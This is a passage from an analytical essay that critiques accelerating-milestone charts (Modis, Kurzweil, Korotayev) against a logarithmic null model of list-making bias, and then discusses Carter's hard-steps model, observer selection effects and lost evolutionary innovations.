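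Modis had no direct way to measure how fast complexity had grown. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all the milestones were about equally important. On those assumptions, the complexity a milestone adds is inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. His graph of rising complexity therefore replots the shrinking gaps in another form, and it cannot be used to confirm that they reflect anything real.

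Modis's method also favoured even spacing on a logarithmic scale. To find the clusters, he sorted the dates into time buckets that grow logarithmically with age, with one cluster in each bucket. Modis says this choice was not arbitrary, because he had first plotted the dates on ordinary scales with buckets of different sizes. The result is still very close to what the logarithmic null model predicts. In the table of milestones that Modis later published in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), 26 of the 27 milestones that have a successor are between 1.5 and 4 times as old as that successor. The exception is the last pair, dated 50 and 5 years before 2000.

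Sagan's list is an especially clear example of how a timeline's format can determine the gaps. One day of his calendar stands for about 41 million years, and in the dates Modis assigned to the list, the ten entries from 570 to 210 million years ago are exactly 40 million years apart. In recorded history, where one second of the calendar stands for about 475 years, the entries are mostly 400 to 500 years apart. Modis remarked that Sagan seemed to be reporting on each time bucket in turn. Someone who took the dates at face value would conclude that evolution produced a milestone every 40 million years and that civilization then produced one every five centuries.

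The Britannica list does not have this problem, and it shows no acceleration over one long stretch. Its gaps from the first land plants 420 million years ago to the mass extinction 66 million years ago are 50, 10, 20, 60, 50, 30, 60 and 74 million years. A logarithmic timeline should have produced shrinking gaps here too, so this stretch is evidence against both the null model and steady acceleration. Modis himself concluded that major events came at a fairly constant rate for almost 800 million years before the rise of the apes and humans.

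### Whether the chart can be extended

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used Modis's data in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, in which he predicts a profound transformation of human capability around 2045. His chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots the time from each event to the next against the time from the event to the present. Both axes are logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line running down towards the present, and Kurzweil takes this as evidence that evolution and technology have accelerated.

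The null model also predicts a straight line on a log-log plot, because if each gap is a fixed share of the event's age, the gap falls tenfold whenever the age does. The 2006 blog post tested this proportionality on Modis's data with ordinary axes and got an R² of 0.7, so a straight line accounted for 70% of the variation in the gaps. This is a weak test, because the few oldest events largely determine the result on ordinary axes. The ratios between successive dates are better evidence, and they agree with the null model more closely.

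The chart stopped about 30 years before Kurzweil's book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, the journalist Kevin Drum extended the line to his own day and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the writer Kevin Kelly argued that any such chart puts the singularity at the time the chart is drawn, so one drawn in 1800 would have put it in 1800.

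Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He said that a trend can be extended only on a linear time axis, and that his chart was meant only to show that the pace had increased in the past. He was right about the extension. A logarithmic axis runs from ten years ago to one year ago to a tenth of a year ago and never reaches the present, let alone the future. Extending the line along this axis therefore produces ever shorter gaps just before the date the chart was drawn.

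But this reply doesn't make the chart evidence for the past acceleration Kurzweil says it shows, because the null model produces the same line without any acceleration. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had already raised a related objection in *Postscript Re* (2000), where he asked whether such trends predict anything or just connect an arbitrary selection of milestones.

### Korotayev's curve

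The most impressive statistics in this debate come from a reanalysis by Andrey Korotayev, who studies large-scale patterns in history. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, converted each gap into a rate by dividing one by the gap. If the next milestone comes after 100 years, for example, the rate is 0.01 milestones a year. He then fitted the equation

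rate = *C* / (*t\** − *t*)^β,

where *t* is the calendar date and *t\** is the date at which the rate would become infinite. He chose the constants *C* and β and the date *t\** to match the data as closely as possible. When β equals 1, the curve is a hyperbola, and the rate doubles every time the remaining time halves. Korotayev fitted it to Modis's milestones, in the version Kurzweil used, and to a separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov.

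| List | Events | *C* | β | *t\** | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis and Kurzweil | 27 | 2.054 | 1.003 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
| Panov | 20 | 1.886 | 1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |

Korotayev says he seriously doubted how Modis and Panov had selected and dated their events. He began to take the lists seriously when he saw how closely one simple equation matched both. A similar equation fits the growth of world population up to the early 1970s. He thinks the fits reveal a real regularity in the planet's evolution over about 4 billion years.

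However, his equation has the same form as the logarithmic null model. With β equal to 1 and *C* equal to 2.054, the gap after each milestone is 1/2.054, or 49%, of the time remaining until 2029, so each milestone is about half as far from 2029 as the one before it. The milestones are evenly spaced on a logarithmic timeline measured back from 2029 instead of from the day someone made the list. The five invented events in the earlier table would give β = 1 and an R² of exactly 1, with the list-maker's present as *t\**.

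A very high R² is also easy to get from data like these. The ages on the Modis list span about eight powers of ten. Suppose events are spread evenly over that range on logarithmic axes, and each gap is typically wrong by a factor of two. A factor of two is 0.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so the errors contribute a variance of about 0.3² = 0.09. The trend contributes 8²/12, or about 5.3. R² would still be 5.3 / (5.3 + 0.09), or about 0.98. Modis warns more generally that two straight lines can be perfectly correlated even if one is nearly vertical and the other nearly horizontal.

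Under the null model, *t\** should be close to the time of writing, and Modis took the year 2000 as his present. The dates 2029 and 2027 roughly fit this, though they look more striking because they agree with each other and fall close to Kurzweil's predictions. A difference of about 30 years is tiny on a scale of billions. It may come largely from the end of the list, where Modis's last gap is 45 years, much longer than a steady halving of the remaining time would give if it ended in 2000.

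Even people who accept the pattern disagree about what it implies. Korotayev sees no reason to expect the rate of change to become enormous in 2029 and interprets that date as a turning point after which change slows. Modis fitted an exponential curve and a logistic (S-shaped) curve to his milestones. They fitted about equally well, with confidence levels of 30% and 70%, and he preferred the logistic, which puts the fastest change around 1990. He still expects a slowdown in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026). So the milestone dates would be weak evidence about the future even if the past acceleration were real.

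### Many lists, one present

Korotayev's best argument for a real pattern is that two people found it independently. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, neither knew of the other's project, and Korotayev found that they had no sources in common. Modis used only works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were by Russian scientists and 9 more were Russian translations. Their lists also differ. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few of them correspond. Only the origin of life has much the same name and date on both lists.

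Agreement between independent lists is good protection against one author's peculiarities. If a single palaeontologist overrates trilobites, the others will correct for it. But agreement does not protect against a bias that all the authors share, and everyone who contributed to these lists lived within a few decades of each other. If several people stood in the same doorway and each photographed a different row of evenly spaced lampposts, the distant posts would look crowded together in every picture. Taking more pictures from that doorway would not reveal that the posts were evenly spaced.

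In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber makes this point about Kurzweil's historians, who he says "are all contemporary". He imagines a historian in 1525 looking back at the printing press in about 1444, the European rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. The second gap is half the first. If the gaps kept halving, the later ones would add up to another 24 years, and history would converge in about 1540.

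Schmidhuber matched a list of events from 40,000 years of human history to a scale on which each interval is half as long as the one before, converging in about 2040. He warned readers that he might be biased, because he was born in 1963 and would very much like to see it happen. He suggests that the pattern may come from how people and societies remember the past. They may give equal amounts of memory to ever longer stretches of time, as on a logarithmic timeline, so that the period from 4 to 8 lifetimes ago gets about as much room as the period from 2 to 4 lifetimes ago.

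Modis and Panov chose different events but got the same curve. We would expect this if milestones really came at a hyperbolic rate, since two reasonable samples of them should both follow the curve. But we would also expect it if list-makers spread whatever events they choose over a logarithmic timeline, so the agreement does not settle the matter either.

The lists in Modis's collection are less independent of each other than the collection is of Panov's work. Modis acknowledges that he supplied the dates for one list and guessed the whole of another, and that the remaining lists heavily influenced both. He included his own list partly because the other authors had neglected the twentieth century, when the gaps are shortest. A third list began as a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

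Modis also conceded, in an afterword to the 2012 chapter, that fading memory alone would be enough to explain the pattern. Someone had told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either.

*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) tries to reduce the problem by using only 14 milestones since the domestication of fire, arguing that people are unlikely to have forgotten events of the utmost importance within such a short period. But even if nobody has forgotten the older events, recent ones can crowd a list because the list-maker still decides how important each event was. Schmidhuber's historian, for example, finds a convergence in only about 70 years.

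Some evidence suggests that forgetting alone is too slow to produce these lists. For events to be evenly spaced on a logarithmic timeline, those ten times as old have to be ten times as sparse. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) measured how quickly people collectively forget earthquakes, murders, terror attacks, aviation accidents and the deaths of notable people. Memory fell quickly at first and then much more slowly, roughly in proportion to age to the power −0.3. At the slower rate, an event ten times as old is about half as well remembered.

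If important events happened at a steady rate and their chance of being listed fell with age at this slower rate, the probability that at least two of five listed events fall in the last 300,000 years would be about 2 in 100,000. That is hundreds of times higher than under random timing but still very small. A rate based on news events may not apply to something as remote as the origin of sex, and a list-maker can favour recent events without having forgotten older ones. Still, the calculation suggests that a sceptic should blame the way people construct timelines more than a general failure of memory.

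### Tests that could tell the difference

Lists from earlier centuries would provide the most direct test, because different events were recent when they were written. If Korotayev's curve describes the world, milestones converge on 2029 no matter when the list was written. In 1600, 429 years remained until that date. One milestone later, about 51% of that time, or 220 years, would remain, so the year would be 1809. The curve therefore allows only about one milestone between 1600 and 1800.

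If list-makers cause the crowding, a list written in 1800 would be crowded just before 1800. Suppose its events were spaced as on Korotayev's curve, but counted back from 1800, and the list stopped about five years before it was written, as Modis's did. Starting 200 years back and multiplying by 0.51 each time gives events about 200, 103, 53, 27, 14 and 7 years before 1800. The list would have five or six milestones in a period where Korotayev's curve has one. That difference would be noticeable even if list-makers disagreed about many of the events.

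Kelly's Franklin and Schmidhuber's historian are imaginary, but many real chronicles and universal histories survive from those centuries. A researcher could collect them, apply one rule for what counts as a major entry, and check whether the entries cluster near the date each work was written. The test would cover only the last few thousand years, since nobody in 1800 knew when cells or sex had appeared. But those years contain the shortest gaps, and a bias there would be a good reason to distrust the rest of the timeline.

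Another approach is to measure rates without a list of great events. In his response to Modis, printed with *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Kurzweil relies on the number of calculations per second that a constant dollar will buy, which he says has grown at least exponentially for well over a century. This measure does not depend on anyone's memory or judgement of importance, so the logarithmic null model cannot explain its growth. But it covers one technology over a very short part of the history in question, and cannot show that sex or brains sped anything up.

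For the earlier transitions, researchers could use Yudkowsky's proposed measure, the time a new adaptation takes to displace an old one. They could also count the new forms that appear in periods of equal length, correcting for the loss of older rocks. Pope's comparison of culture with biological evolution does not rely on milestone lists either, so it is unaffected even if the milestone charts are worthless as evidence.

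The charts can also be used to predict future milestones. On Modis's exponential curve, each gap was about 2.1 times shorter than the last, so all future milestones would arrive within about 26 years. In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reported that this curve predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, none of which had appeared, while the logistic curve predicted one in about 2033. By 2025 he was counting AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet and expecting the next one around 2050 to 2052. If AI is a milestone, it arrived later than the exponential curve predicted and earlier than the logistic curve predicted. Testing the curves against future milestones would again require a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as one.

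## What observers who descend from the successes can learn

Even a complete and accurately dated list of transitions would describe a planet on which all of them happened. Yudkowsky illustrates the difficulty with a large group of lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks in a row. Some of the locks take ten hours on average and others a hundred, so almost everyone runs out of time. If only the few who open all five report how long they spent on each, their reports barely show which locks were harder, because these lockpickers spend about as long on a ten-hour lock as on a hundred-hour lock.

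Historians on Earth are like the successful lockpickers. The transitions that led to humans are the locks, and the five hours are the period in which the planet can support life. The histories that anyone can observe are not a fair sample of all histories, and philosophers call the resulting distortion an observation selection effect.

### Why the difficulties cancel

Yudkowsky also gives a simpler case with two locks. Lock A takes between 0 and 200 hours to open and lock B between 0 and 20, with every time in each range equally likely, so A is ten times as hard. A lockpicker has two hours to open both.

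The chance that a lockpicker takes between 1.5 and 1.6 hours to open A is 0.1/200, or 1 in 2,000. The chance of taking between 0.4 and 0.5 hours to open B is 0.1/20, or 1 in 200, so the chance of both is 1 in 400,000. Swapping the two times doesn't change this, because each lock must still open within one particular tenth of an hour, and the chance of that is still 1 in 2,000 for A and 1 in 200 for B. Among the successes, a long time on A with a short time on B is therefore as common as the reverse.

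Making A harder reduces the number of lockpickers who succeed but does not change how long the successful ones spend on each lock. One lockpicker in 2,000 opens both locks. On average, those who succeed spend 40 minutes on A and 40 minutes on B, and have 40 minutes left over. If A were a thousand times harder, only one in 2 million would succeed, but these averages would not change.

The physicist Brandon Carter applied this reasoning to evolution in 1983. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) gives the general result. Let *T* be how long a planet can support life, and suppose that intelligent observers can appear only after *n* steps happen in a fixed order. Once step *i* becomes possible, it has a constant chance λᵢ of happening each year, so the expected wait is 1/λᵢ years. Carter calls a step hard if its expected wait is much longer than *T*.

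A hard step has almost the same chance of happening in any year of the window, because it has probably not happened yet. The probability that the steps happen in *n* particular years, in the right order, is therefore about

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ.

The years do not appear in this product, so every set of dates in the right order is equally likely. The dates behave like *n* points that someone has thrown at random onto a line of length *T* and then numbered from left to right. These points divide the line into *n* + 1 parts with the same average length, so the expected date of the *r*-th step is

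*rT* / (*n* + 1).

The formula no longer depends on the rates. With two locks and two hours, it puts the first at 40 minutes and the second at 80 minutes, as before. Carter's model also gives a reason for the random timing assumed in the simplest null model for five events.

This makes it hard to infer a law of accelerating optimizers from the dates of past transitions. Suppose two planets can each support life for 5.5 billion years, and observers can appear on them only after four hard steps. On the first planet, each new optimizer makes the next one ten times easier to reach, so the expected waits are 100 trillion, 10 trillion, 1 trillion and 100 billion years. On the second planet, the waits run in the opposite order. Observers on both planets should expect to find that their four steps happened about 1.1, 2.2, 3.3 and 4.4 billion years after their planet became habitable. They could not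 use the dates to tell whether optimizers had become better or worse at producing their successors.

Carter thinks sex allowed evolution to proceed much faster, but he bases this on the way sex combines genes. Under his model, the spacing of later hard steps could neither support nor refute the claim.

In successful runs, the time a step takes indicates its difficulty only if the step is easy. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote an example from Hanson in which people have one hour to open five locks with expected times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. A typical success might have times of 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two shortest times probably belong to the two easiest locks, but the other three are too similar to tell apart. Even a lock with an expected time of a million years would take only 0.2 to 0.3 hours on average in successful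 runs. So a gap that fills a good part of the window may belong to an arbitrarily hard step, while a gap that is tiny relative to the window probably belongs to an easy one.

In *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, Hanson concludes that life may be very unlikely to start even though it appeared early on Earth. In *New Hard Steps Results*, he calls the similar durations of hard steps "non-intuitive" and notes that the result holds only if each step's chance of happening stays constant over time.

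### Carter's six steps

Carter infers that some steps were hard from the timing of intelligent life on Earth. It took more than 4 billion years to appear, and the Sun will probably make the planet too hot for it in about another billion. Evolution and the burning of a star are different processes, so there is no obvious reason for them to take similar lengths of time. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than this, most observers would live on young planets. If it usually takes far longer, most planets never produce observers, and the few that do tend to produce them late. Carter thinks the second explanation is more plausible than a coincidence.

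The time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable indicates how many hard steps there were, because on average it is as long as the gaps between steps. In 1983, Carter assumed that Earth would stay habitable for about another 5 billion years, which suggested one or two hard steps. Later climate models lowered the estimate of the remaining time to about 1 billion years, and he raised his estimate to between four and eight steps. Watson (2008) put the best guess at four.

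Carter then matched six steps to events on a list of major events compiled by Schopf, the palaeontologist who announced the disputed 3.5-billion-year-old microfossils. The table below compares the dates of these events with those the formula gives, assuming that the window opened when Earth formed 4.6 billion years ago and will close in 1 billion years. The last column gives the standard deviation, a measure of how far a date typically falls from its average.

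| Step | Carter's date (billion years ago) | Expected date (billion years ago) | Standard deviation (billion years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | Too early to date | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| Cyanobacteria | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Eukaryotes | 1.8 to 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Sex | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Animals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Human civilization | Now | 0.2 in the future | 0.7 |

The dates agree well with the formula, but Carter had seen them before he settled on six steps. He considered one hard step for each of the four geological eons, but rejected this because two of the eons are about twice as long as the others. He gave each long eon a second step, which made the spacing more even. He also warns that the scatter is too large to take the best-fitting number of steps very seriously.

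### How much the dates reveal about difficulty

Most researchers before 2021 assumed that the steps were hard and estimated their number. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) instead fixed the number and estimated how hard the steps were. Inference's *A Lonely Universe* compares this task to testing crows on a range of puzzles of unknown difficulty.

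Their longest version has four steps: life, eukaryotes, sex and human intelligence. They started by treating every order of magnitude of expected waiting time as equally likely, from a few minutes (about the doubling time of the fastest bacteria) to 10 billion billion years. They then updated these probabilities using the fossil dates and corrected for observers being able to see only histories in which every step finished in time.

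The dates limit how easy a step could have been, but not how hard. If a step took a billion years, its expected wait was almost certainly longer than 100 million years. But as the expected waits grow, the probability of seeing dates like Earth's levels off above zero, so very long waits fit the record as well as moderately long ones. Without the correction for selection, the same calculation would have made it almost certain that every step would happen within 100 billion years.

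In the four-step version, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found only a 0.03% probability that a planet like Earth has a better than 1% chance of producing intelligence in time. Their starting assumptions had put that probability at 18%. The result depends heavily on the longest waits they allowed, because long waits and extremely long ones fit the dates equally well. In a three-step version, the probability that a planet like Earth has a better than 10% chance rises to 10% if no expected wait can exceed about 40 billion years. They consider that limit unrealistically low, but the fossil record cannot settle the question. The levelling off matters more for comparing optimizers, and it does not depend on the choice of limit.

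### A history without hard steps

Daniel Mills and three colleagues propose a different explanation in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They surveyed published lists of hard steps and took the five most popular candidates: life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two to three times the shortest. They accept that we would expect this spacing if the steps were hard.

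They argue, however, that each step may have happened fairly soon after Earth's environment allowed it. The air contained almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and eukaryotic cells probably needed some. Oxygen reached roughly its present level only about 400 million years ago. Humans need more than half of that level to live anywhere permanently, so they could not have done so for about 91% of Earth's history. On this account, humans appeared late because Earth was uninhabitable for them earlier, and Carter was wrong to treat the environment as a fixed background. Each innovation might also appear unique because rivals died out or never got started. Testing that possibility requires evidence about lost and repeated innovations.

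Oxygen does not explain all the dates. Life and photosynthesis arose before there was much oxygen, so Mills and colleagues suggest other conditions for them, such as an ocean cool enough for cyanobacteria or enough dry land and fresh water. How much oxygen the first animals needed is still in dispute. And if the air could support humans 400 million years ago, something else has to explain the wait since then. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved Carter's model. They propose to test their own by looking at the atmospheres of other Earth-like planets, where signs of oxygen-producing life should be common if there were no hard steps.

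Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already included changes in oxygen. In one version, the second-to-last step could not happen until 800 million years ago, and intelligence could not evolve until 340 million years ago, when vertebrates lived on land. This made fast rates more probable, but more than 60% of the probability still went to rates that gave intelligent life less than a one in a trillion chance of appearing.

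Hanson replied to the reassessment in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, which he updated in February 2025. He grants that any one step may have waited for the right conditions, or for a slow process to finish. He objects that this does not explain why the steps are roughly evenly spaced, or why the usual gap between them is about as long as the time that remains. He thinks that without hard steps, this match between the gap and the remaining time could only be "a remarkable coincidence". He also asks why the universe looks empty if planets like Earth usually produce civilizations. An intermediate position is possible, since Carter's formula would still apply to any hard steps if one subtracted the time Earth spent waiting for better conditions.

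The even spacing is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. Carter's formula gives equal gaps only on average, and in any one history they should vary a lot. If four gaps follow Carter's model, there is only a 10% chance that the longest is at most three times the shortest. The five popular candidates are therefore more regular than hard steps would usually be. This may be partly because Hanson and Watson treated even spacing as a sign of a hard step, which gave writers who followed them a reason to prefer evenly spaced candidates. The match with the remaining time does not have this problem, but it is a single comparison, and estimates of when plant life will end range from 1.0 to 1.9 billion years from now.

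Neither explanation helps us use the early gaps to measure optimizers. If Carter is right, selection has hidden how difficult the steps were. If Mills and colleagues are right, the gaps mostly reflect how long the oceans and atmosphere took to change, and a short gap might mean only that oxygen rose quickly. Living things produced that oxygen, so one innovation could still have sped up another, but by changing the air, not by improving the search for designs.

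### Why selection cannot explain the recent gaps

Selection makes long gaps hard to interpret, but it does not produce very short ones. If there are *n* hard steps in a window of length *T*, the probability that a particular gap is no longer than *s* is 1 − (1 − *s*/*T*)ⁿ, or about *ns*/*T* when *s* is small. With six steps and a window of 5.6 billion years, the probability is about 5% for a gap of at most 50 million years, 0.2% for 2 million years, and 1 in 90,000 for 10,000 years.

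Yudkowsky uses this reasoning to judge how hard it was for evolution to produce human intelligence. He thinks the origins of life and of multicellular organisms could have been hard steps, and that there might be another between spiders and lizards. The time from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo sapiens* is too short for a hard step. He puts the time from mouse-like ancestors to humans at about 50 million years, which makes a hard step improbable but not quite impossible. He concludes that getting from mice to humans is "no more difficult than it looks".

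Shulman and Bostrom similarly infer that at most one hard step has happened in the 6 million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. They cannot exclude one, because a step that had been possible since the first animals could have happened only 2 million years ago. Two would be much less likely, since the whole wait for the second would have to fit into those 6 million years.

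Writing and science came even faster, so they were probably not hard steps once people had language. This part of Yudkowsky's list holds up best after the correction. Observer selection can explain why sex took a billion years or more to arrive, however difficult that step was, but it cannot explain why writing followed humans within about 2 million years, or science followed writing within about 10,000. Something became easier after humans appeared. But this is a single contrast between biology and human culture, and it does not show that each optimizer on the list made the next one easier to reach.

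The leftover time also limits how much luck a selection effect can hide. If all *n* hard steps happen within a window of length *T*, the probability that the last one happens by time *t* is (*t*/*T*)ⁿ. If the window is 5.5 billion years long and observers appear after 4.4 billion, this is 0.8ⁿ. Shulman and Bostrom report Hanson's figure of 21% for seven steps. For a hundred steps, it would be about 2 in 10 billion. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection could not have sped up the evolution of intelligence uniformly through hundreds or thousands of lucky steps. If it had, observers would almost always appear just before their planet became uninhabitable.

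Selection could produce shrinking gaps if catastrophes can undo steps. Carter assumed that steps are permanent, but an asteroid impact could wipe out the organisms that carry an innovation. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* extends his model to include such catastrophes. Suppose that some form of complex life typically lasts 100 million years before a catastrophe destroys it, and that the next step is hard. On most planets, the next step never happens. Where it does, it has to come before the catastrophe, so the gap averages about 100 million years however hard the step is. If more complex life is also more fragile, later gaps will be shorter.

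Selection is a doubtful explanation for the human part of the record. It could shorten the time from farming to industry to less than 10,000 years only if farming normally disappeared within about that time and industry was very unlikely to develop first. Shulman and Bostrom think that at plausible rates of catastrophe, the effect on Carter's model is much smaller than it first appears, because longer periods also offer more chances to complete the remaining steps.

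Even a step that was truly hard for evolution need not be hard for engineers. Yudkowsky points out that evolution has produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times, despite their efficiency, because few intermediate forms are useful, whereas people can picture the finished wheel and build it. He predicted, with little confidence, that if evolution's hard step also slowed self-improving AI, many different systems would probably get stuck at about the same point, below the general intelligence of a mouse. In 2013 he saw no particular sign of such a barrier.

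### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

The argument so far has assumed that our existence tells us nothing about how hard it is for observers to evolve. Philosophers disagree about this. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates 10 people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates 1,000. Someone who knows all this discovers she is in one of the first 10 rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

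The self-sampling assumption is that observers should reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers in their reference class, such as all intelligent beings. On this assumption, the woman should think heads and tails equally likely before she learns her room number. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and if it landed tails, only 1% of people are. When she learns that she is in one of those ten rooms, she should therefore favour heads by 100 to 1.

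The self-indication assumption adds that one's existence favours hypotheses with more observers. Before she learns her room number, the woman should favour tails by 100 to 1, because tails produces 100 times as many people. Her room number then favours heads by 100 to 1, so the two cancel and she considers heads and tails equally likely.

The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions have very different consequences for evolution. Suppose intelligence appears either on most planets with life or on only 1 in 10^1000 of them. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, self-sampling does not distinguish these hypotheses, because all such beings find that intelligence evolved on their planet in either case. They have to use other evidence, including the dates. The self-indication assumption multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by around 10^1000, because that hypothesis implies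 about that many times as many observers like us, so evidence favouring the second by a trillion trillion to one would barely matter.

When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues adopted the self-indication assumption in their model, it ruled out extremely slow rates and reversed their main result. They note that it also practically guarantees that the universe is exceptionally large or infinite, whatever cosmologists observe. Shulman and Bostrom similarly say that some people may object to drawing such strong conclusions from almost no evidence. They add that the assumption may favour an intermediate difficulty, where intelligence usually takes several billion years to evolve. It does not favour making intelligence as easy as possible, because if intelligence evolved very quickly, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as Earth.

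A defender of accelerating optimizers could adopt the self-indication assumption to recover some information from the early gaps. If the steps were not very hard, the time each one took is a rough guide to its difficulty, though it is only a single observation. On the dates used earlier, natural selection took 2.7 billion years to produce sex, and human brains came 1.1 billion years after that. If two steps are equally difficult and each has a constant chance of occurring every year, the first will take at least 2.5 times as long as the second in about 29% of histories. So even with no selection effect, these two gaps would be very weak evidence that the later step was easier.

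### Whether observers should expect a recent speed-up

Population size could introduce a different kind of selection. Farming and industry allowed far more people to be alive at once, so a randomly chosen person is more likely than a randomly chosen year to come from the time after these changes. Shulman and Bostrom do not apply their rules to this question, and the argument that follows is an inference from the self-sampling assumption.

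In a simple example, 10 million people live on a planet for 100,000 years, and then industry raises the population to 5 billion for 200 years. Each period contains a trillion years of human life. A random moment from those lives is equally likely to fall in either period, although the industrial period lasts only 0.2% of the time. So the inhabitants should not be surprised to find a great speed-up in their recent past.

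This explains why people are likely to live after a speed-up, but not why they should live *just* after one. If the population of 5 billion lasted for a million years, only about 1 in 5,000 of the people alive after the speed-up would live in the first 200 years. An early position would be typical only if the large population did not last. Philosophers call the inference from an early position to a short future the Doomsday argument, and several developed the self-indication assumption to resist it.

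The speed-up on this planet was real. Its population grew 500-fold, and its historians could measure how quickly. But selection can make such jumps look more typical than they are. Suppose that farming begins on 1,000 planets with equal populations. The population then grows a thousandfold on ten of them and stays the same on the other 990. About 91% of the people alive afterward would live on those ten planets. Most people would therefore find an enormous jump in their past and might conclude that farming usually causes one, although it did so on only 1% of planets.

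Anyone who uses past jumps to predict the next one should therefore expect it to be somewhat smaller than the record suggests. Past jumps helped determine how many people would be around to study them, but the size of the next jump has no effect on whether people alive today exist. Nobody can say how large the correction should be without knowing how much the effects of farming and industry vary between planets, and Earth provides only one example of each.

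## Finding failed, stalled and repeated transitions

A guidebook to restaurants that have stayed open for fifty years makes the restaurant business look easy because it leaves out the ones that closed. This is survivorship bias, and research can reduce it, for example by finding the closed restaurants in old telephone directories. No similar record exists of planets where observers never evolved, so only models like Carter's can correct for the selection of whole histories. But much of what failed on Earth left evidence in the form of fossils, tools or living relatives.

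Some of the missing cases are optimizers that changed little after they arose, as animal brains did for hundreds of millions of years by Yudkowsky's own account. Others are transitions that led into a long slow period. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) calculates that the human population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC. Even at that upper limit, it would take about 95,000 years to double. The rest are innovations that disappeared, such as bone toolmaking among the people of Tasmania.

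### Why old innovations look unique

The older an innovation is, the harder it is to find out whether it happened more than once. *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations* (Vermeij, 2006) compares 23 innovations that biologists usually consider unique with 55 that evolved repeatedly. The unique ones include the genetic code, sex, feathers, turtle shells and human language. The repeated ones include eyes, ears, venom injection and multicellular bodies. According to Live Science, most of the unique innovations are more than half a billion years old, with language as the exception, while many of the repeated ones came much later.

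Either early evolution was less repeatable, or early repeats happened and the evidence vanished. Vermeij favours the second explanation and describes two ways the evidence could have been lost. First, small groups die out. He looked at groups that had separately evolved the same innovation fairly recently, such as the labral tooth, which some sea snails use in catching prey. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* reports his finding that 50% to 75% of those groups with a fossil record include five or fewer species. Second, two related lineages can accumulate so many mutations that biologists can no longer tell two origins from one.

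The amoeba *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic bacterium, a repeat that could easily have vanished. It has only three known photosynthetic species, while the older lineage that did the same includes more than 500,000 species of land plants. Mills and colleagues think that if *Paulinella* had lived and died out more than 540 million years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognized its fossils as a second origin. They suggest that some puzzling early fossils that researchers assign to the eukaryotes could also come from separate mergers of simpler cells.

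The main objection is that a lack of evidence cannot show that any origins were lost. The fossil record would look much the same whether sex had ten lost origins or none. Vermeij's argument weakens the inference that a transition with one known origin happened only once, but it does not give a forecaster any new cases to count. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler also argued that a trait built from many genes is unlikely to disappear from a lineage without leaving a trace in its descendants. That is a fair reply where descendants survive, but Vermeij's small groups often have none.

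Other evidence suggests that history limits what can evolve again. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* contrasts Vermeij's conclusion with research by Conte and colleagues, who found that the longer two species have been separated, the less likely they are to evolve the same adaptation through the same genes. The two results may be compatible, since Vermeij counted similar adaptations whether or not they used the same genes.

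Vermeij's later work also makes it seem more likely that early uniqueness is real. In a 2026 study of molluscs described by UC Davis, 46 of 96 traits first appeared in the group's first 96 million years, and the other 50 took another 444 million. New traits thus appeared about a quarter as often in the later period. Lost evidence would tend to hide early traits, so it is unlikely to explain this decline. Vermeij told UC Davis that events are unique in the earliest stages of a history and that later "things just get repeated over and over again". But molluscs need not have evolved more slowly. A trait can appear for the first time only once, so first appearances would become rarer even if molluscs kept reinventing old traits at a steady rate.

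An innovation can also be unique because its first success prevented a second. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* applies this idea to phototrophy, the use of light as a source of energy, which evolved in two chemically different forms. One makes better use of limited light and the other of limited protein. Together they left little opportunity for a third, even if one might have evolved easily on a planet without competitors. Because more successful innovations leave fewer opportunities for rivals, this could help explain why some of the innovations that changed the biosphere most, which *A smartphone analogy to explore the origin of animals* calls "Black Swan events", happened only once.

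### Branches that did not lead to humans

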